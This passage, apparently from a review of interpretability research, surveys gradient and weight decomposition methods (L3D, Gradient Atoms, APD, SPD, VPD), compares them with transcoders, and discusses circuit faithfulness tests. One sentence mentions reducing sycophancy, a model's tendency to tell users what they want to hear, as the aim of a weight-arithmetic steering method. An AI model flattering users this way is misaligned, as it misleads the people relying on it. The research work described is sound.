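If the weights move a distance δ along v, the first-order estimate of the change in D is

δ(v·g)

L3D therefore relies on the same assumption as attribution patching, that a slope measured at one point predicts the effect of a larger change. Chrisman and colleagues cite the success of attribution patching as a reason to expect this to work. But L3D also requires that directions an input doesn't use stay unused when the weights change.

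A single ReLU shows how this can fail. Let the output be max(0, wx − 1), with w = 0.5. For x = 3, the output is 0.5 and its slope with respect to w is 3. For x = 1, both the output and the slope are zero. Raising w by 0.2 changes only the output for x = 3. Raising it by 1 also changes the output for x = 1, from 0 to 0.5, even though the slope for that input was zero at w = 0.5.

Chrisman and colleagues tested directions in two of the toy models by moving the weights along them. In the five-feature model, moving along one direction mainly changed the outputs for inputs containing the corresponding feature. Outputs for inputs with overlapping features changed slightly, and a large enough move could turn a computation off completely. The squaring model is a harder test because its outputs depend on the weights in a more complicated way. Moving along a direction again had a large effect on outputs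 for the intended inputs and little effect on others. Much larger moves began to change outputs for unrelated inputs, but far less than for the intended ones. When the weights were moved along several directions at once, the corresponding outputs mostly changed independently.

These results support the first-order assumption in small networks whose inputs are mostly inactive. The paper doesn't compare the predicted size of each change with the measured size, so the evidence is mainly about which inputs change.

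### L3D in a language model and an image classifier

Chrisman and colleagues then decomposed one attention block of TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories. They learned 100 directions from 10,000 short texts, and each direction can include all four of the block's weight matrices. Attention is a sensible place to try L3D because researchers have had difficulty extracting features there with sparse dictionaries.

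Chrisman and colleagues judged most of the directions interpretable. For example, one mattered most when the text ended in "Thank" and the next word was "you", and another mattered after "Lily and", where the model had to supply a second name. However, they had no objective score for interpretability and didn't compare the directions with SAE features. Some of their favourite directions seem to combine different things. The top examples for one include both "shook his", followed by "head", and "looked at each", followed by "other". These may have something in common, such as being set phrases, or the direction may be polysemantic.

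L3D's reconstruction error was 40 per cent. The paper's formula defines this as a ratio of lengths, so the reconstruction misses about 16 per cent of the gradient's squared length. The worst autoencoders for Pythia-70M missed roughly the same share of the variance in their activations. A sparse feature circuit keeps what its autoencoders miss as an error node, but L3D has no equivalent, so its list of directions does not show what the missing 16 per cent does.

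Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one block of MobileNetV3-small, an image classifier. The reconstruction error was lower here, at 23 per cent, but about 40 per cent of the directions were never used, and many of the others were harder to interpret. Some responded to animal faces, colours or backgrounds.

They report no perturbation tests for either of these networks, so it is unknown whether moving the language model's weights along the "Thank" direction would change only predictions of "you". Each decomposition also covers a single block and has no edges, so it doesn't show where the block's inputs come from or how later layers use its outputs.

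### How Gradient Atoms works

In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) decomposes gradients to find out what a model learned during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to particular tasks. Researchers usually study this by choosing a behaviour and scoring every training document by how much it contributed. Rosser argues that a model learns something like arithmetic from hundreds of documents that push its weights in similar directions, so researchers should look for those shared directions.

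The model was Gemma-3 4B IT, an open chat model from Google, and the data were 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. Rosser fine-tuned it using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a product of two small trained matrices to each chosen weight matrix. The additions had rank eight and applied to two of the attention matrices in each of the 34 layers, giving 2.2 million trainable weights. The method has five steps:

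1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each training document with respect to the trainable weights.
2. Project the gradients onto 50 high-curvature directions in each of the 136 small matrices, using a refinement of K-FAC, and divide each coordinate by the square root of its curvature. This shortens each gradient to 6,800 numbers.
3. Scale every gradient to length one and learn a dictionary of 500 directions, called atoms, such that a few atoms approximately reconstruct each gradient.
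4. Score each atom's coherence, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents that use it most.
5. Convert the atom back into a direction in the trainable weights.

The division in the second step stops steep directions from dominating. Suppose two documents have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the curvatures in the two directions are 100 and 1. The gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because the large first coordinate hides the difference in the second. Dividing by the square roots of the curvatures gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

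The projection keeps only the highest-curvature directions. In OLMo-2 7B, removing low-curvature directions particularly damaged recall of rarer facts. If fine-tuning stores facts in a similar way, the projection could remove much of the evidence of them before the dictionary is trained. Rosser acknowledges that the projection loses information and that 5,000 documents may not cover rare behaviours.

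*ELROND* (Skierś, Trzciński and Deja, 2026) applies a similar approach to diffusion models, which generate images. It decomposes the gradients from different images for the same prompt and finds directions that change visual attributes.

### Which atoms were coherent

Most of the 500 atoms weren't coherent. Only 43 had a coherence above 0.1, and five were above 0.5. Those five corresponded to short factual questions (0.73), grammar editing (0.67), yes-or-no classification (0.65), simple arithmetic (0.64) and sorting items into several categories (0.61). Rosser labelled the atoms by reading the 20 documents that used each one most.

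The atoms grouped documents by the kind of response required, regardless of subject. Bulleted and numbered lists had separate atoms, and two atoms corresponded to asking the user for missing input. Of the 50 most coherent atoms, three involved grammar correction and five involved code generation. The dictionary therefore sometimes splits one broad skill into several directions, as SAE dictionaries do.

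The results also depended heavily on the sparsity penalty. A typical atom was active on about half of the documents when the penalty was ten times smaller, and no atoms were active when it was ten times larger. Rosser doesn't report the coherence of random groups of documents, so a coherence score of 0.1 is hard to interpret.

As with gradient clustering, opposite effects at different tokens can cancel, and the gradients reflect the loss that remains after training, which may differ from what the model has learned. The second problem affects L3D less because L3D uses the divergence from a random output, which doesn't shrink as the model gets better at its task.

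### Steering with atoms

Rosser chose five atoms and moved the model's weights along each one by five different amounts in each direction. Each atom had its own 100 test questions, about 60 that invited the behaviour and 40 that didn't. A simple text search detected the behaviour, for instance by looking for at least two lines that began with a bullet point. The table gives the percentage of responses with the behaviour before steering, and the highest and lowest percentages across the ten moves.

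| Behaviour | Coherence | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.65 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Code | 0.20 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Asking for missing input | 0.11 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.10 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.10 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33 to 94 per cent is the clearest success. The percentage also changed steadily with the size of the move in both directions. But only about 60 of the questions invited a list, so at 94 per cent, about 34 of the 40 neutral questions must have received one too. Moving along this atom makes the model write lists almost regardless of the question. That is useful for steering, but it differs from what Chrisman and colleagues found in their toy models, where the effect was largely confined to the relevant inputs.

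The other increases were much smaller. With 100 questions, sampling error alone is about five percentage points, and the table gives the best of ten attempts. The increases for numbered lists and asking for missing input could therefore easily be noise. Coherence didn't predict which atoms would work, since the yes-or-no atom was far more coherent than the bulleted-list atom but increased its behaviour by only 12 points.

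Suppression is weaker evidence, although it looks more successful, because a model that has stopped working properly also stops writing numbered lists, and the text search would count that as suppression. At the largest moves along the yes-or-no atom, the model lost coherence. A move large enough to stop it asking for missing input made it reply only "Okay." Rosser reports no comparison with random directions, which would show how much suppression comes from general damage. Rosser also claims that all five behaviours fell to near zero, but code fell only to 28 per cent.

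### How far the slopes can be trusted

Gradient Atoms relies on first-order estimates too. A direction that many documents' gradients share should reduce the loss on those documents after a small step, and steering assumes that a much larger step will still produce the same behaviour. LoRA makes this less certain. If B and A are the two small matrices and the atom moves them along b and a, the weight change they add becomes

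(B + αb)(A + αa) = BA + α(Ba + bA) + α²ba

The first-order estimate leaves out the last term. If A and B are both 1 and a and b are both 0.1, setting α to 10 raises the product by 3, from 1 to 4, while setting α to −10 lowers it by only 1, to 0. The first-order estimate is a change of 2 in each case. Equal steps in opposite directions can therefore have effects of different sizes, even if the rest of the model is linear. This may contribute to the lopsided steering results, although Rosser suggests that numbered lists were hard to increase because they were already common.

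Rosser tried both directions for every atom because the dictionary gives atoms arbitrary signs. Rosser could have used the signs of the documents' coefficients to predict which direction would strengthen the behaviour. That would have tested the first-order assumption better than choosing the better direction after trying both.

In general, the error of a first-order estimate for a measure m has a limit of the form

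|m(θ + δv) − m(θ) − δ(v·∇m)| ≤ ½Cδ²

where v has length one and C is the greatest curvature of m along the path. With a slope of 0.4 and C = 0.2, a step of 0.1 has a predicted effect of 0.04 and an error of at most 0.001. For a step of 2, the predicted effect is 0.8 and the error could be as large as 0.4. The gradient at the trained weights doesn't give C, so it can't show how far a researcher can safely move.

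In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derive a bound of this kind for the effect of LoRA changes on a model's activations. They use the first-order estimate to turn weight changes into directions to add to the activations, and report that this controls behaviour more accurately than existing activation-steering methods. This is encouraging evidence that slopes can remain useful for changes large enough to affect behaviour. Reducing the second-order terms in the bound further improved the steering's accuracy, which suggests that curvature was limiting it. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a similar first-order link between weights and activations, and warns that it may fail for large changes.

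*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary fine-tuned model with a version whose outputs change linearly with the weights, using the gradients at the starting weights. The experiments used rank-eight LoRA on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the weights moved a distance of 2.52, and the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions was 0.54. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting weights reduced the distance to 0.29 and the divergence to 0.32, a much smaller proportional drop. Some of the divergence may come from training the two versions separately rather than from error in the linear approximation.

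In work on activations rather than weights, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the estimated and actual effects of ablating single SAE features in four language models. Gradient-based estimates had the correct sign far more often than probe-based estimates. This helps in choosing features but doesn't show how well gradients predict the size of an effect.

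Two of L3D's authors soon became more sceptical of gradient-based scores. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) describe these scores as often poor approximations of causal importance and use ablations instead. They cite *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, which the L3D paper cites in support of using gradients. Both readings are reasonable, because the rough gradient-based estimates in that study were good enough to choose edges for a circuit but explained little of the variation in the true effects. L3D also uses gradients to choose directions, so they may be good enough for this even if they can't predict the effect of a large change to the weights.

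A weight direction for steering can also come from fine-tuning, rather than from a gradient at a single point. *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced task vectors, the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task. Adding a task vector improves performance on the task, and subtracting it is meant to reduce performance. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes a model once to show a behaviour and once to show its opposite, then uses the difference between the two weight changes. The researchers applied this to reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adding a full task vector to the original weights recreates the fine-tuned model, so that step doesn't depend on a first-order estimate, though larger steps and combinations of vectors still need testing. However, someone has to choose the behaviour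 and collect training data for it first, which Gradient Atoms was designed to avoid.

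## Splitting the weights of a small language model into parts that sum to it

The directions that L3D and Gradient Atoms find don't have to add up to the network's weights, so a list of them can leave out much of what the network does. A stricter family of methods splits the weights into components that sum to the original weights. On any given text, removing all but a few of these components should leave the network's output unchanged. Researchers, mostly at Apollo Research and Goodfire, developed three such methods between January 2025 and May 2026, each later one meant to fix faults in the one before.

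### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three requirements in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. The components should sum to the network's weights, each input should use as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple, meaning that it has low rank and spans few layers. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), uses gradients to score every component on an input, much as attribution patching scores features. It keeps the k highest-scoring components, with k fixed, runs the network with only their sum as its weights, and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's.

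APD was tested on toy networks. In the model that stores five features in two dimensions, the natural components are the five columns of the weight matrix, one per feature. Singular value decomposition can't find them, because a matrix with two rows has at most two singular directions. APD found all five, pointing in almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.998) but about 11 per cent too short. In another network, 50 neurons approximate 100 functions, and APD found a component for each function.

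APD was impractical for much larger models. Each component is as long as the whole parameter vector, so splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 components would require storing 280 billion numbers. The results also depended heavily on k, and nobody knows in advance how many components a real network uses on each input. The gradient scores were another problem, because if they selected the wrong components for an input, training then adjusted those components to handle that input.

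One of the toy results was probably also wrong. APD split the second weight matrix of the 100-function network into about 100 components. A later method split it into 50 pieces that the network seems to need together on every input, which suggests the matrix is a single mechanism of rank 50. Nobody was sure of the right answer for that matrix beforehand, so it was a slight overstatement to say that even this toy network had a "known ground truth".

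### Replacing gradients with random ablations

The later method was Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in June 2025. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c, so storing it takes only two vectors. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Several subcomponents can together form one parameter component.

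SPD has no k and no gradient scores. For each subcomponent, a small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on the current input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.6. The masked network has to give the same output as the original, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero. A subcomponent should therefore get an importance of zero only if the network can lose any amount of it, in any combination with the other unimportant ones.

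On the toy models of superposition, SPD recovered the correct directions, with lengths accurate to within about 3 per cent. It also passed a test that APD failed. Bushnaq and colleagues put an identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, between the two layers of the five-feature model. SPD split this matrix into two subcomponents, the fewest that can add up to it, even though five features pass through it. But the researchers had still decomposed only toy models, and in the deeper ones the results varied with the random starting point.

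### Two facts in GPT-2 small

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* extended SPD to transformers in November 2025. SPD's importance networks process one token at a time, so in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", they might have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the second matters more for predicting what follows. The paper adds a small attention layer so that the predicted importance can depend on other tokens.

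The paper then decomposes GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. It finds 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP, two are active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions of one athlete's subcomponents in the original model made his sport a much less likely prediction and had little effect on the prediction for the other athlete. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit removed only the link from the athlete to the sport.

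Two sentences leave most of the model unused, so training can build a new, smaller circuit from the spare subcomponents instead of finding the one GPT-2 already has. The paper notes this risk and tries to prevent it by replacing only some of the weight matrices at a time. The suppression test is better evidence because it changes the original weights and doesn't rely on the predicted importances. But two sentences can't show what else these directions do, and a decomposition of a language model should cover all the text the model handles.

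### How VPD works

When Bushnaq and colleagues applied SPD to whole language models, random ablation was too weak a test. The average result over random masks can be good even when particular masks do great damage. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each shift an output, half by +0.1 and half by −0.1. With random masks, the shifts mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.3 in either direction. Keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones gives a total shift of 5. In decompositions trained without protection against such masks, they could find some that made the model's predictions worse than random.

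Their new method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an opponent. During training, an optimiser adjusts the values of r to damage the output as much as it can, and the decomposition learns to withstand the result. VPD also keeps whatever the subcomponents miss as a remainder, Δ, so the sum is exact:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

The remainder always has an importance of zero, so the network should work without it. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

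| Loss | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | The important subcomponents suffice on average |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks found | They also suffice in bad cases |
| Importance minimality | Total importance over all subcomponents and tokens | Each token needs few subcomponents |
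| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | Unrelated mechanisms get separate subcomponents |
| Remainder size | The squared entries of Δ | The subcomponents account for the weights |

The frequency loss favors splitting a subcomponent that serves unrelated mechanisms, while the importance loss doesn't. Suppose one subcomponent serves two unrelated mechanisms, each on 50 tokens. Its importance adds up to 100. Splitting it in two gives 50 + 50, so the importance loss stays the same. The frequency loss multiplies each total n by log₂(1 + n), so the split lowers it from about 666 to 567. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best one.

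VPD replaces SPD's many small importance networks with one large transformer. It reads the inputs to every weight matrix at every token, including later tokens, because a subcomponent's importance at the token "teachers" may depend on whether a verb follows. Going by its published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose.

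### The 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model on part of The Pile and used VPD to decompose its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They left out the embeddings, which hold more than half of the model's 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which VPD used 9,972. An average token needs 205 of these, or eight to nine per matrix. The decomposition took about 13 billion tokens of training text, a quarter of the amount used to train the model.

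A subcomponent counts as "used" if its average importance is above one in a million. In the second layer, the query matrix, which helps determine where attention goes, has only 15 used subcomponents. Fifteen rank-one matrices can add up to a matrix of rank 15 at most, while this one has 768 rows and columns. Unless its rank is very low, most of it must lie in subcomponents that VPD treats as never mattering. Requiring the parts to sum to the weights is therefore a weaker constraint than it sounds, because the unused subcomponents can make up whatever the used ones leave out. The evidence that the unused ones are unimportant has to come from the ablation losses.

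The table shows how well different versions of the model predict new text without the remainder. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Version | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
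| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Masks equal to the importances | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Raising the loss from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token from 6.7 to 5.3 per cent, a modest drop given that about 98 per cent of the subcomponents in use were removed. The training shares look much worse because loss falls slowly late in training. They are still a useful warning, since keeping only the important subcomponents raises the loss by about as much as the last 88 per cent of training lowered it. A long enough search can also still find masks that wreck the model's output.

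### The comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the closest alternative to VPD because they are also meant to describe what an MLP computes. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did. This held for three ways of counting the units, which matters because a transcoder feature and a VPD subcomponent contain different numbers of parameters.

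However, VPD had an advantage in this test because it is trained to match the model's final output, while standard transcoders are trained to match the output of each MLP. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders on the final output too, VPD's lead disappeared. The table shows how much these transcoders increase the loss under the conditions they were trained for and under different ones. "Clean" inputs come from the original model, while inputs with errors include mistakes made by transcoders in earlier layers.

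| Method | Same conditions as in training | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

(Keeping every subcomponent with an importance above zero cost the whole model only 0.23 in the earlier table, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.)

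The best transcoders predict text better than VPD when conditions match those in training, but most of them fail badly when conditions change. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLPs. I think that is right, since a transcoder that had only learned what an MLP does should also work when the others change. VPD's stability is an advantage for explaining the model, but it doesn't show that VPD gives a shorter or more accurate description than a transcoder trained for the same purpose.

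To test how easy the units were to interpret, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several passages on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. They did not ask people to rate the units. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as standard transcoder features and better than features trained on the final output, but only when importances below 0.1 were ignored. Ignoring them is reasonable because removing the subcomponents below that threshold raised the loss by only 0.01.

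### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries tend to divide broad features into narrow ones. This is called feature splitting, and it makes it hard to say how many features a model has. Weight decomposition can also produce such splits, although Braun and colleagues argued that it avoids them because extra components would stop the parts from summing to the weights. Suppose part of a network multiplies a number by 2. A decomposition could use one component of 2 on texts about cats, a second component of 2 on texts about dogs, and a third of −2 that it never uses. The three sum to 2 and each text needs only one of them, but the network does the same multiplication for cats and dogs.

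Ablating components in any combination reveals the trick. On a text about cats, the dog component and the −2 component both count as unimportant, so a mask can include either one. Including the dog component multiplies the number by 4, and including the −2 component multiplies it by 0. Bushnaq and colleagues say this kind of interference is the main reason VPD should not split features.

When VPD was run with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents, the number in use and the quality of the reconstruction stayed about the same. But for transcoders, increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 32,000 greatly increased the number in use. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't use more subcomponents just because more are available.

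A second test is less convincing. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how many units in a small decomposition had more than one match in a larger one, counting two units as a match if the directions they write had a cosine similarity above 0.5. They found that 57.0 per cent of units did for per-layer transcoders and 2.7 per cent for VPD. But when they repeated VPD with different random seeds, the average similarity between a subcomponent's write direction and its closest counterpart in another run was 0.48, already below the threshold. Since VPD decompositions match one another this poorly, one would expect few units to have more than one match whether or not VPD splits anything.

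The differences between seeds are a separate problem. Standard per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 on the same measure, and cross-layer ones scored 0.61. VPD's whole rank-one matrices scored 0.28, but they have to match in both the direction they read and the direction they write, and random matrices scored only 0.01. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, speaking of *the* mechanisms of a network is misleading, and a researcher who names a subcomponent should check whether a similar one appears in another run.

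### Attention spread over several heads

VPD's most distinctive results concern attention. It decomposes the query and key matrices that produce the attention pattern. A sparse autoencoder can find features in an attention layer's output, but these don't explain why the layer attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed in their transcoder graphs.

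For a token with activation x attending to an earlier token with activation x′, the attention score in head h is, leaving out the effect of distance and a constant scale,

score = Σ (v_c · x)(u_cʰ · u_c′ʰ)(v_c′ · x′)

The sum runs over all pairs of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent c′, and u_cʰ is the part of u_c that belongs to head h. One pair can affect the scores in several heads at once. Suppose the query subcomponent's activation v_c · x is 3 and the key subcomponent's is 2. If their write directions have an inner product of 0.5 in one head and 0.1 in another, the pair adds 3 to the score in the first head and 0.6 in the second.

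The model's second layer has a head that puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token. Researchers would usually call this a previous-token head and treat the whole head as the unit of analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each important on more than 96 per cent of tokens. Removing this pair's contribution to the attention scores destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where it was substantial. Ablating the query subcomponent also greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. This is strong evidence that the behaviour isn't confined to one head.

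A more selective query subcomponent responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only when they follow "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is". The key subcomponents it interacts with respond to those words, so it has nothing to match after "she". The matching is crude and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Most of the query subcomponent's weight lies in one attention head, with some in a second, so a head would have been a reasonable unit of analysis here.

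### Editing the model's emoticons

If subcomponents are parts of a model's mechanism, changing one should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". The edit had to depend on context so that it would not affect ordinary colons.

They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon. They chose one, left its read direction unchanged, and replaced its write direction with the output direction for the letter "o". The edited model then predicted "o" after the start of an emoticon, but the edit also had some unwanted effects on other text.

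To evaluate the manual edit, they compared it with fine-tuning the same matrix using LoRA. The fine-tuning rewarded "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised changes to the surrounding tokens. With 10 training examples, fine-tuning disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit for the same success at producing "o", but it did worse on text in general. With 947 examples, it did better than the manual edit on both.

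Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, which makes the manual edit's loss to fine-tuning more disappointing. However, the edit was the first one they tried, and the fine-tuning examples were passages on which the chosen subcomponent was important, so fine-tuning relied on VPD to find its training data. Editing subcomponents could still be useful when nobody has good training examples or when a person needs to understand exactly what changed, though SHIFT has a similar appeal and stronger evidence behind it.

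### Why look in the weights?

Braun and colleagues reason that because training changes a network's weights, the mechanisms it learns must be in them. They contrast their "parameters-first" approach with "activations-first" methods such as sparse feature circuits, which find features first and then look for the connections between them. Nothing in an autoencoder's training makes those connections few or simple. A layer that only rotates its input is one component in the weights, but describing it with features could require thousands of them, densely connected.

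Braun and colleagues also think weights could settle what a feature is. They propose counting a property of the input as a feature only if it activates a particular mechanism in the network. Researchers often define a feature as a property of the input, but that definition includes "contains a cat or a car", which few people would want to count. Under the proposal, "cat or car" would be a feature only in a network with a mechanism for that combination.

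VPD's developers also argue that a transcoder can find a solution the original MLP could never have used, because it replaces the MLP with a wider network that has different nonlinear functions. Subcomponents only re-express the existing weights, so any combination of them is a set of weights for the same architecture, and an edit to one can be applied directly to the model. The same method also works for both attention and MLP layers, which have usually needed different kinds of dictionary.

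This last argument is much stronger against transcoders than against sparse feature circuits. Marks and colleagues keep the SAE errors, so the original model's own weights still do all the computing, even if the features are badly chosen.

VPD also relies on a learned helper, a network much larger than the model, which determines which subcomponents count as important on each token. This network could hide some of the complexity that the short list of subcomponents appears to remove. The reconstruction losses limit this, because a wrong importance should change the output, but nobody has explained how the network determines importance.

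Bushnaq and colleagues themselves raise the more basic objection that a short list of the weights used on a text isn't a short description of the computation, because subcomponents can interact in complicated ways inside the MLP's nonlinear functions. Their graphs for single prompts reduce each interaction to a gradient score, much like the edges of a feature circuit, and are likewise unreliable where the gradient is misleading. Bushnaq and colleagues also lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is. Braun and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with measuring simplicity by rank, which depends on how a network is divided into layers, so a mechanism spread over two layers can look more complex than the same mechanism in one.

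The small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B also weaken the claim that a network's own units are too tangled to use. Llama 3.1 8B is much larger than any model decomposed with VPD, and finding the neurons required no extra training. VPD may still find cleaner units, but its developers compared it with transcoders, not neurons.

No published study appears to have applied a weight decomposition and a sparse feature circuit to the same behaviour in the same model. The transcoder comparison measures how well each method reproduces a whole model, not whether they find the same explanation for a behaviour such as choosing a plural verb. Someone could test this by running VPD on Pythia-70M and checking whether the subcomponents that matter for agreement read and write the same directions as the features in the published circuits. The experiment looks feasible because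 Pythia-70M is about the size of the model that VPD decomposed, its training text also came from The Pile, and Marks and colleagues have already trained its autoencoders and written the agreement prompts.

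## Testing whether a circuit leaves anything out

Suppose two parts of a network, A and B, add +5 and −5 to an output on some text, and the rest of the network adds 3, so the output is 3. Removing A and B together leaves it at 3. Removing only A lowers it to −2, and removing only B raises it to 8.

A circuit that leaves out both A and B would get perfect scores on the two tests that Marks and colleagues used. The faithfulness test removes A and B, and the output is still 3. The completeness test keeps both, and they cancel, so the output is 0. Neither test removes B while keeping A.

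VPD, the weight decomposition method of Bushnaq and colleagues, sets a stricter standard. If a text doesn't need certain parts, it should be possible to remove, weaken or keep each of them in any combination without changing the output. Write a and b for the fractions of A and B that remain. The output is then

3 + 5a − 5b, with a and b anywhere from 0 to 1

The usual test checks only a = b = 0. VPD requires every choice of a and b to give about 3, so it has to count both parts as important. With 100 supposedly unimportant parts, there are about 10³⁰ ways to remove some and keep the others, which is too many to try, so Bushnaq and colleagues use adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser searches for the most damaging combination.

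Leaving out two parts that cancel is often harmless when explaining a single text, but it causes problems when researchers combine explanations of many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example, in which someone invents a separate component for each text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. Removing all the other components always gives the right output, but the components are just a lookup table, which someone could build without looking inside the model. Like the separate components for texts about cats and dogs, they fail the stricter test because they interfere with one another.

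### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the two standards on the prompt "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", their 67-million-parameter model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the decomposition fixed and searched for a small set of subcomponents that would still predict "her". In one search, they removed all the other subcomponents. In another, the set also had to withstand random and adversarial ablations of the others. They repeated both searches for "The prince lost his crown." The table gives the probability of the correct pronoun.

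| Graph | Parts | Others removed together | Others removed at random | Adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", small | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her", large | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", large | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six-part graph is easy to read. Four subcomponents carry the female gender of "princess" to the position of "lost", and the other two detect the verb and promote a pronoun. Removing one of the six from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", and the same pathways contribute most strongly in the 150-part graph.

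According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the small graph lacks the parts that suppress competing predictions. For example, one omitted part might promote "his" while another holds it back. Removing both does no harm, but an adversary can keep the first and remove the second. Random ablation wasn't enough to expose this. When the researchers required a graph to withstand only random ablations, the resulting graph had 14 parts, and an attack still pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

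There is a similar gap for a prompt with an opening angle bracket followed by "u, v". The model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. A graph of 14 parts predicts the closing bracket correctly when everything else is removed, but fails completely under adversarial ablation. The graph found with adversarial ablation has 158 parts.

The bracket prompt also provides the best evidence that the usual test can mislead, because it includes a comparison with the full model. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" from the full model lowers the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the 158-part graph, with everything outside the graph also removed, leaves the probability at about 1.000. Someone using only that test would conclude that the model doesn't need this attention layer for this prompt. Under adversarial ablation, the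 probability falls to 0.021, close to the result for the full model.

### Circuits that do better than the model

The six-part graph gives "her" a higher probability than the model does, and Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as further evidence against such graphs. The model gives other words a total probability of 0.414, and a full explanation should account for those predictions too. If a circuit gives the right answer a much higher probability than the model does, it probably leaves out whatever made other answers more likely.

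But the 150-part graph gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when the other parts are removed, which is even further from 0.586, so by this measure it is the worse of the two. This is probably because the search rewarded a high probability for "her" and not a match with the model's full set of predictions. Overconfidence therefore suggests that something is missing, but it doesn't show which graph is missing more.

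*MIB*, the benchmark for interpretability methods, handles this problem by splitting faithfulness into two scores. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections. Then

performance score = ∫ f(k) dk

distance score = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

A circuit that beats the full model gets a better performance score but a worse distance score, so the two can give very different impressions of the same method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that integrated gradients, applied to Gemma-2-2B on sentences like the one about Mary and John, had a performance score of 3.20 and a distance score of 0.04. The two scores must come from different sets of circuits, because an area of 3.20 under the faithfulness curve would put the distance at 2.2 or more. The circuits with the high performance score probably leave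 out the components that push against the right answer. They show how to make the model better at the task, but they don't explain how it normally behaves.

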